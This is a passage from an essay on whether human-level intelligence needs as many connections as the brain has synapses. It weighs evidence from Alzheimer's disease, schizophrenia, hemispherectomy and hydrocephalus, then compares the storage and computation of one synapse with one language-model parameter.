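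PET scans of SV2A, the protein that marks synaptic terminals, have extended these findings to living patients. Among 45 people with early Alzheimer's disease, those with more SV2A scored higher on mental tests overall and in each of five areas of ability. SV2A also predicted their scores better than grey matter volume did. In a conference abstract by O'Dell on the same question, SV2A accounted for roughly 29% of the differences in patients' overall scores (η² = 0.29) after adjustment for age, sex and education. Shrunken tissue can make a scan's signal look weaker than it is, but η² was still 0.23 after correction for this.

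PET scans and microscope studies give different estimates of synapse loss in the neocortex. *In vivo PET of synaptic density as potential diagnostic marker* reports that PET studies find a loss of about 10% there, compared with up to 40% in and around the hippocampus. Part of the difference between the methods may come from scanning patients at an earlier stage. The methods also measure different quantities, since PET estimates synapses per unit of tissue. If the tissue shrinks as synapses disappear, density falls less than the total does. In an early study of 10 patients described in *SV2A PET imaging in human neurodegenerative diseases*, the hippocampus had 41% less SV2A signal and 22% less volume than in healthy people. Multiplying what remains (0.59 × 0.78) gives 46% of the normal total, a loss of 54%. The true loss was probably somewhat smaller, because shrinkage accounts for some of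 the weaker signal.

Giorgio, Soleimani-Meigooni and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging Synaptic Density in Aging and Alzheimer Disease with [18F]SynVesT-1*, asked whether synapses can make up for lost tissue. Among 27 people, those with little grey matter in the temporal lobe but a high SV2A signal there had relatively well-preserved scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination. N2 predicts this, but 21 of the 27 were healthy people who mostly scored close to the maximum, so the result depends heavily on the other six, who were patients.

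### What these correlations can show

All this is good evidence that adults use their synapses and that losing them does harm. Some of the evidence is causal. Koffie, Hyman and Spires-Jones (2011), in *Alzheimer's disease*, review experiments in which small clumps of amyloid made animals lose synapses and perform worse on cognitive tests. But the clumps also interfere with the strengthening of surviving synapses, and so with learning. Alzheimer's disease kills neurons too, so a patient's decline is the combined effect of missing synapses, malfunctioning synapses and dead cells. A correlation between synapse loss and decline can't show how much each contributes.

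The number of synapses can't be the whole explanation. Going by the average that Tang's group found, a patient who had lost 35% of the synapses throughout the neocortex would still have about 107 trillion there, which is above the usual threshold of 100 trillion. Children lose a similar share or more to pruning without becoming less capable. Unlike the patient, they start with a surplus, but it probably also matters which synapses are lost, because Alzheimer's disease destroys connections that hold what the patient has learned.

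Losing synapses is also different from never having had them. Pulling a third of the wires out of a telephone exchange would ruin it, even if an engineer could have built a working exchange with half the wires. Alzheimer's disease shows how well a mature brain works when damaged. But the human version of the claim also covers people whose brains developed with fewer synapses from the start, and Alzheimer's patients tell us little about them.

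### Schizophrenia

Researchers have long suspected that schizophrenia involves too few synapses, and patients tend to score below average on intelligence tests. For *Whole brain grey matter synaptic terminal density, age and intellectual functioning* (2026), Onwordi, Whitehurst and colleagues scanned 43 patients and 26 healthy volunteers. Grey matter levels of SV2A, a protein used as a marker of synaptic density, were about 10% lower in the patients. The patients' current IQ, measured in a subset of each group, was about 10 points lower, and their IQ before the illness, estimated with a reading test, was about 8 points lower.

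If the missing synapses caused the lower scores, patients with less SV2A should have had lower IQs. They didn't. The correlations were:

| | Current IQ | Estimated IQ before illness |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 0.30 (20 people) | 0.04 (21 people) |
| Patients | −0.23 (25 people) | 0.06 (33 people) |

None of these correlations was statistically significant. Onwordi's team designed the study to detect correlations of about 0.6, so it could easily have missed weaker ones. For the 20 healthy volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, which is consistent with either no link or a strong one. The results count against a strong link among patients, for whom the interval for current IQ extends only up to about 0.18.

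The timing doesn't fit well either. Many patients have lower intellectual ability before they become ill, but *Synaptic Terminal Density Early in the Course of Schizophrenia* compared 21 patients at an early stage with 21 volunteers and found no significant difference in SV2A in most regions. SV2A may also vary without any change in the number of synapses, as it may in healthy people. *Widespread synaptic density loss in schizophrenia follows molecular and network architecture* found low SV2A across much of the brain but does not rule out this explanation.

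Onwordi and colleagues also point out that two previous studies of schizophrenia, which had reported links between SV2A and cognition, tested 155 correlations between them and found five that were significant, without correcting for the number of tests. If SV2A had no relation to cognition, a 5% significance level would still produce about eight significant results by chance (0.05 × 155). This is a reason to be cautious about the tally in the previous section, in which 20 of 24 studies linked lower SV2A to poorer cognition, because a study that runs enough tests is quite likely to get a positive result by chance.

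### Too many synapses

Fragile X syndrome, the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability, seems to be associated with a surplus of synapses. A mutation switches off the gene for FMRP, a protein that normally limits the production of other proteins at synapses. Irwin and colleagues (2001) examined the temporal and visual cortex of a few patients after death and found more spines along the dendrites than in other people. More of the spines were also long and thin, a shape typical of immature spines.

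In autism the evidence is more mixed. Hutsler and Zhang (2010) found a higher density of spines on some cortical neurons from autistic people, most often in those with lower cognitive ability. Guomei Tang, David Sulzer and colleagues (2014) attributed the surplus to reduced pruning. Between childhood and adolescence, spine density in the temporal lobe fell by nearly half in non-autistic people but by only about 16% in autistic people. In mice with a mutation that causes similar symptoms, the drug rapamycin restored pruning and made social behaviour more normal, but it had neither effect in mice whose neurons could not break down and recycle their own components. But a PET study by Matuskey and colleagues (2024) found about 17% less of the synaptic protein SV2A in autistic adults than in non-autistic adults. The surplus may be confined to certain ages, brain regions or groups of autistic people.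 Intelligence among autistic people ranges from severe disability to well above average.

Why would extra synapses do harm? One proposal is that they add noise. Suppose that a neuron's useful inputs deliver a signal of size S, and that it also has k irrelevant inputs, each of which fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of σ. The fluctuations partly cancel, so the total noise grows as the square root of k, and the ratio of signal to noise is

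S ÷ (σ√k).

Doubling the irrelevant inputs reduces this ratio by 29%. A neuron could avoid the problem by weakening those inputs until they had almost no effect, so the argument holds only if the neuron has surplus inputs and also fails to weaken them enough.

Another proposal is that extra spines upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. Extra spines mean mostly extra excitatory synapses, which would make neurons fire too readily unless inhibition increased to match. This would help explain why seizures are common in both fragile X syndrome and autism. Alternatively, the number of spines may matter less than their maturity. Immature spines tend to be unstable, and a brain that keeps forming and losing them may have trouble retaining what it learns. In that case, the surplus would be more a symptom of poor maturation than a cause of disability.

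Mice with the human gene SRGAP2C had extra synapses and learned a touch task better than ordinary mice, which suggests that a surplus is not harmful in itself. Given this result and fragile X syndrome, premise C4 (that more capacity brings more ability) needs a qualification when applied to brains, which is that the brain must be able to control and use the extra connections. But the harm a surplus can do is not evidence against needing a large number of synapses.

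### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy that arises in one hemisphere of the brain by removing that hemisphere or cutting all its connections to the other one. They do this mostly in children. Disconnected tissue can stay in the skull, but it no longer contributes to thinking. Either way, the patient loses the use of about half of the cortex, so the operation comes closer to testing N2 than any disease discussed so far.

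Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six adults aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. Their scores on the verbal and perceptual parts of an intelligence test, where 100 is average, were:

| Hemisphere lost | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
| Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
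| Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |

The verbal scores average 105 and the perceptual scores 85. Two people who lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in the majority of people, had above-average verbal scores.

The team used functional MRI to see which regions of the remaining hemisphere were active at the same times. Regions that normally work together as a network did so about as strongly as in healthy people. But activity in separate networks was more closely coordinated than usual. In four of the six patients, this coordination was stronger than in 95% of a comparison group of 1,482 people. This could be how half a cortex takes on the work of a whole one, though it could also be a by-product of the missing half. The scans measure changes in blood oxygen, so they can't show whether the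 hemisphere had grown extra synapses, and nobody counted its neurons or synapses.

The researchers chose these six because they were high-functioning, which makes them good evidence of what is possible and poor evidence of what is typical. For that, a better source is Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, who tried to follow up every child to have the operation at one hospital between 1968 and 1997. An average of five years after surgery, the mean IQ was about 60. It varied greatly with the original illness:

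- 73 in children with Rasmussen syndrome, in which inflammation gradually destroys one hemisphere
- 78 in those with strokes or malformed blood vessels
- 37 in those whose cortex had developed abnormally

All three groups had lost about the same amount of tissue, so the amount lost can't explain a gap of roughly 40 points. Abnormal development can affect both hemispheres, and most of these children had had seizures since their first year.

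The operation itself usually did not lower a child's score. Of the 53 children whom Pulsifer and colleagues could compare before and after, 34 changed by less than 15 points, 11 declined and 8 improved. The low scores were mostly present before the operation, as they are in epilepsy more generally. In *Long-term neuropsychological trajectories in children with epilepsy*, which covers all kinds of brain surgery, the median IQ before the operation was already 75.

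Someone who thinks dense synapses are necessary can fairly argue that the operation took no abilities from the child because the removed hemisphere had already stopped doing useful work. But that would mean the high-functioning patients had been relying on half a cortex since before surgery, which makes their abilities harder to explain.

Losing the use of a hemisphere does seem to weaken some abilities. In *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people whose surgeons had disconnected a hemisphere. Some showed a pattern called crowding, in which the remaining right hemisphere takes over language and the spatial and other non-verbal skills it would normally support suffer. People with this pattern typically scored about 85 on verbal tests and 65 on non-verbal ones, compared with about 72 and 74 in the rest. The team defined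 crowding as a verbal advantage of at least 10 points, so the gap within the first group is expected. More interestingly, that group had better verbal scores but worse non-verbal scores than the other patients. If half a cortex has room for either set of skills but not for both at full strength, that supports C1, the premise that total capacity matters.

The table above fits this idea only loosely. All six people scored higher on verbal than on perceptual tests, but four of them had lost the right hemisphere, which is enough to explain their weaker spatial skills. Of the two who had lost the left hemisphere, one had a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of only 6.

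A few people have done well after losing the use of most or all of a hemisphere in their teens or adulthood, although young children are widely thought to recover best because their brains can still reorganise. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, tested three adults without a working right hemisphere, two of whom had their final surgery at 15 and 20. They had an average IQ of 94, against 99 in a healthy comparison group. Their seizures had begun years before surgery, which may have given the healthy hemisphere time to take over. That can't explain the case of a middle-aged man described by Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) in *Case Report*. He lost the use of almost a whole hemisphere after a sudden stroke in adulthood, but the researchers called him high-functioning six years later.

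### Hydrocephalus

The most famous cases involve much less brain than this. In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the cavities inside the brain, and pushes the surrounding tissue outwards against the skull. John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield, scanned hundreds of people with hydrocephalus, and Roger Lewin's 1980 article in *Science*, *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, reported his findings. In some of his patients, the ventricles filled 95% of the skull. Many of these patients were severely disabled, but half had IQs above 100. One was a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student had a layer of tissue only about a millimetre thick where most people have several centimetres, and guessed that his brain weighed between 50 and 150 grams.

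If that were right, it would be a serious problem for the human version. A one-millimetre layer lining a 1,400-cubic-centimetre skull has a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres. Even if all of it were cortex with the synaptic density that Tang's group measured, it would contain only about 17 trillion synapses, a tenth of the usual number. But Lorber never weighed the brain or counted its cells or synapses, and he did not publish the case in enough detail for others to check. Early CT scans were coarse, and a thin layer of tissue next to bone is hard to measure on them.

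The usual reply, that the tissue was compressed and not absent, is partly convincing. Brain tissue is mostly water, so pressure changes its shape much more than its volume. If a skull of normal size really is 95% fluid, most of the brain must be missing. An infant's skull can expand, though, and the same volume of tissue then forms a thinner layer over a larger surface. In a skull that has grown to a radius of 8 centimetres, a normal 1,200 cubic centimetres of brain would form a layer 1.9 centimetres thick. Hydrocephalus also tends to damage the white matter next to the ventricles before it damages the cortex. A patient could therefore lose a good deal of brain volume, mainly insulated axons, and keep most of the cortex's neurons and synapses.

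A better-documented but less impressive case is that of a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose ventricles had expanded so far that only a thin layer of brain was visible around them (Feuillet et al., 2007). His IQ was 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a non-verbal score of 70. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) cite him as an example of "remarkably intact cognition". The description is reasonable, since he held a job and raised a family, but about 95% of people have a higher IQ. He too may have had far more cortex than the images suggest, and again nobody counted his neurons or synapses.

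### A missing cerebellum

A few people are born without a cerebellum. Fluid fills the space where it would have been, so the tissue is missing rather than compressed. In 2014, Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman with this condition who had not walked unaided until she was seven. She had moderate difficulties with movement and what the researchers called mild mental impairment.

The cerebellum normally contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, so she may have managed with only a fifth of the usual number. This is strong evidence against ranking brains by their total neurons. It is much weaker evidence against the importance of synapses, because most of the missing cells are granule cells, which are sparsely connected. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are on its Purkinje cells. It has roughly 30 million of these, each with about half a million spines by the earlier estimate, which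 gives about 15 trillion synapses, less than a tenth of the number in the neocortex. A person without a cerebellum may therefore still have about nine-tenths of the usual number of synapses.

### How much loss the human version tolerates

The adults with one hemisphere are the best evidence that a person can be intelligent with far fewer synapses than usual. Half a neocortex has about 82 trillion synapses at ordinary densities. People with one hemisphere can have average or better verbal ability, and several have perceptual scores in the normal range. The human version of the claim is therefore false if it means that people need close to the full number of synapses, or if it sets a strict minimum of 100 trillion in the cortex. It could still be true with a threshold in the tens of trillions. Lorber's student is the only well-known candidate for normal intelligence below that threshold, and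 his case is too poorly documented to settle the question.

The result is different if "dense" refers to inputs per neuron. Losing a hemisphere halves total synapses, but it should leave most neurons in the other half with nearly all their inputs, because most of a cortical neuron's inputs come from its own side of the brain. Alzheimer's disease reduces inputs per neuron, and a loss of only 25 to 35% in the frontal and temporal cortex is associated with dementia. People seem to tolerate losing half the cortex better than losing a third of the synapses throughout it. That could be because each neuron needs many inputs, or because a healthy half of a brain works better than a diseased whole. No patient yet studied has lost a large share of the inputs to each neuron while the remaining synapses stayed healthy, so these cases can't show which explanation is right.

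## What one synapse is worth beside one parameter

Even if people need tens of trillions of synapses, a machine needs as many parameters only if a parameter does no more than a synapse. The counting argument depends on a synapse being worth at least one parameter, and Hinton and LeCun count them one for one, but none of these comparisons is based on a measurement. Synapses and parameters both store part of what a network has learned, and both take part in computation when a signal passes through them. The number of parameters a synapse is worth is quite different for storage and for computation.

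### How many bits a synapse can hold

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so something with N distinguishable states can hold at most log₂N bits. A synapse's states are its possible strengths. Strength is hard to measure directly in many synapses, but it correlates closely with the volume of the spine's head (its bulbous end), which researchers can measure with an electron microscope.

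Spines vary greatly in volume, but some of that variation could be accidental and carry no information. To estimate how much, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus with 287 complete spines (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015). They looked for places where one axon had formed synapses on two spines of the same dendrite. The two synapses have received the same pulses and belong to the same cell, so if experience sets the strength of a synapse, they should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

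The team found 10 usable pairs in the block and 7 more in tissue from two other rats. The spines in a pair were nearly identical in size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, it was 0.39.

Across the sample, the largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team then calculated how many distinct sizes would fit into this range if each size had a spread of 8.3% and an ideal observer could assign a spine to the right size 69% of the time:

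N = ln 60 ÷ ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

Here 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that takes in 69% of a normal distribution. Twenty-six sizes correspond to log₂26, or 4.7 bits. The 69% standard comes from experiments on perception and is fairly lenient. With a 95% standard, the same formula gives about 14 sizes and 3.9 bits. The number of bits falls much less than the number of sizes because halving the number of sizes removes only one bit.

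Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block of tissue with a method that doesn't need such a standard. They sorted 288 spines by volume into bins, starting a new one whenever the next spine differed from the smallest in the current bin by more than the typical difference within a pair. This produced 24 bins. If the spines had been spread evenly among them, each synapse could hold log₂24 = 4.59 bits. They were spread somewhat unevenly, so the figure drops to 4.1 bits.

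The older method tends to overestimate the number of sizes because it assumes that spines come in every size from the smallest to the largest, even where the sample has gaps. It is also sensitive to extreme values. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from an earlier study, the old method's count rose from 26 sizes to 39, while the new method's rose from 24 to 25. The new count is still uncertain, with a standard error of 5.4, because only 10 pairs determine the width of the bins.

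Both figures come from one part of the rat hippocampus, so applying them to the human neocortex is an extrapolation. Bartol and colleagues mention a reconstruction of mouse cortex in which paired spines were also alike, which makes the extrapolation more reasonable.

A synapse may also store information in ways other than its strength. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that treating the brain's wiring as fixed greatly underestimates its capacity, because which neurons connect also stores information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives a simple upper limit on this extra information per synapse, the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. A synapse with 1,000 possible partners could hold up to about 10 more bits. But adult brains may not rewire themselves freely enough to use most of this capacity.

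*The Mechanical Basis of Memory* gives a far higher figure. It proposes that a protein called talin stores data in tiny mechanical switches. If a synapse has 100 talin molecules with eight switches each, it could hold 800 bits. This figure is a rough calculation from an untested theory, not a measurement like the others.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers can measure how much information an artificial network has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of 64 symbols, each chosen at random from a set of 2,048. Each symbol takes 11 bits to record, so one sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

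After training, the team calculated how many bits it would take to write down all the sequences using the model's predictions. Each sequence takes 704 bits if the model has learned nothing and none if it predicts every symbol with certainty, so the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. As the training set grew, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. The true capacity could be somewhat higher, since training doesn't always find the best settings.

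Facts seem to take up more room than random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models on facts such as the capital of the United States and found that the models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The figure may be lower than for random strings partly because a model has to store a fact in a form it can use to answer questions, whereas it only has to reproduce a random string in order.

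The result also depends on the test and on how long training lasts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter when small models had to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to 4 bits. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the Wikidata database if it saw each one 100 times.

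### The capacity calculation

Multiplying these figures by the number of connections gives an estimate of total storage. The comparison below uses the neocortex and a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, which is about the top of Mordecki's range:

- Neocortex: 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ bits
- Model: 1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 3.8 × 10¹² bits

On this estimate the neocortex can hold 88 terabytes, about 190 times as much as the model. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of connections. The neocortex has 143 times as many synapses as the model has parameters, but each synapse holds only 1.3 times as many bits as a parameter. Olin-Ammentorp made a similar calculation for the whole brain and got 59 to 590 terabytes.

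The model's figure is an extrapolation from far smaller networks. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks with 100,000 to about 20 million parameters, the largest of which was a fifty-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Bits per parameter stayed roughly constant across that range, which gives some reason to expect the same of larger models, but nobody has filled a trillion-parameter model with random data to check.

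A more serious problem is that the two lines measure different things. Bartol's team counted the states a synapse can be in, whereas Morris's team measured what a network had stored and could reproduce. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* makes this distinction too. An ideal observer who could inspect every synapse would recover all the bits in their strengths, but the brain has to recover a memory from the firing of its neurons. The two kinds of figure are:

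| | States of one connection | Information stored and recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 4.1 to 4.7 bits | Not measured |
| Parameter | 16 bits | 2 to 3.6 bits in most tests |

Each parameter occupied 16 bits of memory in most of Morris's experiments, so the models stored less than a quarter of what that memory could hold. Increasing the precision to 32 bits raised their capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. If we compare how many bits the possible states of each could encode, a synapse is worth about 0.3 of a parameter (4.7 ÷ 16). If we instead compare the synapse's possible states with what a model can store per parameter, a synapse is worth between 1.1 (4.1 ÷ 3.6) and 2.4 (4.7 ÷ 2) parameters. The second comparison favours the synapse because it assumes that the brain can use every distinguishable strength.

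To replace that assumption with a measurement, researchers would need to know what a whole network of synapses has stored, and studying the synapses one at a time may not be enough. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a theoretical study of a simple memory network, found that a group of synapses can hold information about a memory that none of them holds separately.

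### How much a person remembers

The amount people can be shown to remember is a tiny fraction of this capacity. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains about 10⁹ bits, or a little over 100 megabytes. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer based one of his estimates on a collection of experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a faint memory would raise the score. Often a second group took the same test without studying the material first, which showed how well people could score by guessing.

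Landauer converted the difference in scores to bits and divided by the time people had spent studying. The answer was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, 70 years of 16-hour days would give

2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ bits.

Merkle considers Landauer's estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, put an adult's knowledge of English at 12.5 million bits, most of it the meanings of words. That is about 1% of Landauer's total, which suggests that his estimate is at least not absurdly low.

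If Landauer is right, the neocortex has about 150,000 synapses for each bit a person retains, and 700,000 times the capacity needed to store those bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an artificial network would need about 280 million parameters to store the same amount.

Part of the gap is due to what he left out. His experiments tested people's memory of material they had studied, and Merkle notes that they didn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle. They also left out most of what the brain learns about how to see and hear, and that omission could be very large. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the light-sensitive cones of one eye produce about 1.6 billion bits a second, whereas human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at about 10 bits a second. The neocortex would fill up in five days if it kept everything from one eye. If it kept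 only one bit in 10,000, a lifetime's input would take up about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, a third of its estimated capacity. Nobody knows what fraction it keeps, and much of what the eye sends is repetitive.

Noise could explain some of the rest. A synapse often fails to release its transmitter when a pulse arrives, so a single pulse reveals little about its strength. By the formula that Bartol and colleagues use, averaging the noise down to 8.3% takes about 145 pulses if half of all pulses cause a release, and about 1,306 if only one in ten does. At one pulse per second, that is between 2.4 and 22 minutes, which is too long for a person who has to recognise a face. The brain could get the same precision at once from 145 to 1,306 equally strong synapses that each receive one pulse, provided they fail independently. It would then be using hundreds of synapses to store one number, which would still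 explain only part of a 700,000-fold gap.

Landauer speculates that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more hardware than storage requires. This resembles premise C2 of the capacity view, that extra synapses make learning easier. He stressed the difference between memory content and capacity in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

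His estimate makes it hard to argue that people need 10¹⁴ synapses to store what they know about the world. The case that intelligence requires that many is stronger if most of them are needed for seeing, moving and thinking. Whether they are depends on how much computation a synapse contributes.

### How hard it is to imitate one neuron

Unlike an artificial unit, a real neuron has branching dendrites that can process signals before they reach the cell body. To find out how much this processing adds, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron.

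Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) describes the experiment. The team simulated neurons' responses to thousands of random inputs, using equations from neuroscience, and then trained artificial networks to predict those responses. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) was enough for a simple model neuron, which adds its excitatory inputs, subtracts its inhibitory ones and fires above a threshold. A pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex required seven layers of 128 units each. Nautilus gives five to eight layers as the general range.

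A pyramidal neuron was harder to imitate because it combines inputs over tens of milliseconds, and each input's effect depends on when it arrives and where on the dendrite it lands. An ordinary artificial unit has no equivalent of either the timing or the location.

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 units for one neuron. The number of parameters per synapse is less clear, but a rough minimum is 100. If the network has a separate input for each synapse and connects it to every unit in the first layer, each synapse uses 128 parameters in that layer alone. The network also takes input from earlier moments, which requires more parameters.

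This overstates how much a synapse can learn. Most of the network's parameters describe the physics of the dendrite, which is much the same in every neuron of the same type. A simulation of a million such neurons could share one copy of those parameters and store only the synaptic strengths separately for each neuron. Each neuron might then need close to one parameter of its own per synapse.

Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, describes a more recent *PNAS* study in which researchers used artificial intelligence to model individual neurons. They found that sprawling branches and highly reactive synapses give human neurons significantly more computational power than rodent neurons.

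If so, two brains with the same number of synapses could differ in what those synapses compute, which would support O2, the premise that much depends on what each neuron can do. But a finding that one neuron computes more than another doesn't establish how many parameters a synapse is worth.

One objection to studies that model neurons in this way is that something can be hard to imitate without computing anything useful. Predicting the splashes of a waterfall takes an enormous amount of calculation, but a waterfall solves no problems. Similarly, describing the current through a transistor takes complicated equations, yet a digital chip uses each transistor only as a switch. Much of what makes a neuron hard to predict may likewise be irrelevant to what the brain computes. The inputs in Beniaguev's experiment were random, so the results don't show which features of a neuron matter when an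 animal is doing something.

The complexity may well be useful, because dendrites that respond to particular combinations of inputs could let one neuron do the work of several, as Werbos and Wack propose for humans. But to show this, researchers would have to block that processing in a living animal, leave the synapses intact, and see which abilities suffer. Until then, 100 parameters per synapse only tells us how detailed a simulation has to be, and the number that contribute to intelligence could be much lower.

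### Speed and reuse

Chips are much faster than neurons, so a chip can use a parameter far more often than the brain can use a synapse. At the average firing rate Olin-Ammentorp uses for the brain's neurons, 0.7 pulses per second, a typical synapse receives a signal less than once a second. Across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ signals per second.

He also describes the Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to run language models. Its main memory holds 80 gigabytes, and the chip can read up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can read all of its memory about 41 times a second. A model with 1.05 trillion 8-bit parameters would need at least 14 of these chips, but each chip could still read its share at that rate. A parameter can therefore take part in a calculation about 60 times as often as a synapse.

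Operators usually process many users' requests at once, applying each parameter to all of them every time the chip reads it. With 32 requests at a time, each parameter does about 1,300 multiplications a second, nearly 1,900 times as many events as a synapse handles. This makes the model cheaper to run, but each user's request benefits only from the factor of 60.

Speed can't increase the number of facts a network stores, but it can reduce the number of connections needed for repetitive work. For example, to detect edges throughout an image, an artificial network can apply one filter with 100 parameters at 10,000 positions. The visual cortex can't move a synapse from one position to another, so it needs separate synapses for each. With the same method, it would need a million synapses, or 10,000 for each parameter in the artificial network.

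Few tasks are as repetitive as this, so the ratio doesn't apply to the whole brain. But it is a clear case in which a synapse is worth much less than a parameter, and vision takes up a good deal of the cortex. Language models also reuse their parameters for each piece of text they write, so a smaller network can spend more time on a hard problem by writing out the intermediate steps. The brain can also go over a problem repeatedly, but its neurons fire only a few times a second, so it has to do more of its work in parallel.

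The brain's advantage is that each synapse stores its strength where it uses it. A chip has to fetch parameters from memory, and Olin-Ammentorp argues that this movement of data, rather than arithmetic, often limits language models. This difference affects energy use and cost, but it doesn't make a synapse do the work of more parameters.

### What exchange rates the evidence allows

A synapse probably stores as much as 0.3 to 7 parameters. The low end comes from comparing the states of a synapse with those of a 16-bit parameter. The high end comes from adding 10 bits for the choice of partner to the synapse's 4.7 bits of strength, then dividing by the 2 bits of knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A figure of 1 or 2 is reasonable if the brain uses most of the strengths that Bartol's team could distinguish.

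For computation, the evidence is consistent with one synapse being worth anything from a ten-thousandth of a parameter, for highly repetitive tasks, to 100 or more parameters, for a detailed imitation of a neuron. Neither extreme is a good estimate for the whole brain, so counting one synapse as one parameter, as Hinton and LeCun do, is a defensible guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. N3, the premise that a synapse does at least as much as a parameter, could be true, but nobody has established it.

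At a working range of 0.3 to 100 parameters per synapse, the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses would be equivalent to between 4.5 × 10¹³ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ parameters, or about 40 to 14,000 times as many as the model in the capacity calculation has. Wright and colleagues' lowest figure, 10¹⁵ parameters, falls within this range, but their larger figures require more parameters per synapse than either the storage measurements or the imitation experiments support.

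These totals are estimates of how many parameters it would take to match the brain's synapses. A machine would need that many to be as intelligent as a person only if the brain has few synapses to spare and no other design could do the same work with fewer connections. Landauer's estimate is a reason to doubt that the brain has few to spare, at least for storing facts.

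## How many connections a network needs: theory and pruned networks

Adding connections to a network usually adds capacity, so researchers can measure the effect of density only if they hold something else fixed. They can fix the number of units and vary how many inputs each one has, or fix the total number of connections and vary how many units share them. More inputs per unit can help in the first case and hurt in the second.

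Some arithmetic shows that a network can make up for having few inputs per unit by having more layers. Suppose a decision depends on the weighted sum of 7,000 signals. One unit with 7,000 inputs can add them in a single step. If no unit may have more than four inputs, 1,750 units can each add four signals, 438 units can add those totals, and so on down to a single unit. This tree needs

(7,000 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 2,333 units

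and 9,332 connections, a third more than the single unit, and it takes seven steps. So combining thousands of signals doesn't strictly require thousands of inputs per unit, provided that each unit can pass on a graded total. Real neurons take milliseconds to respond, though, and an animal that needed seven steps instead of one would react more slowly.

### Why granule cells have so few inputs

Some neurons in the cerebellum have very few inputs and others have very many. Granule cells have about four each, from axons called mossy fibres. The granule cells pass their signals on to Purkinje cells, which in rats have about 150,000 inputs each. *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for the difference.

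In their theory, granule cells recombine incoming signals so that a Purkinje cell can more easily learn to tell situations apart. The theory measures how well they do this by the dimension of their activity, roughly the number of independent ways in which it can vary. If all the cells rise and fall together, the dimension is 1 however many cells there are. For M cells whose activity varies equally, it is about

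1 ÷ (1/M + average of ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between two cells. Correlated cells repeat one another, which lowers the dimension.

A granule cell with one input can only copy it. With several inputs and a threshold, it can respond to a particular combination, which gives the Purkinje cell something new to learn from. But if each granule cell connects to K of N fibres at random, two cells share K²/N inputs on average, so their activity becomes more correlated as K grows.

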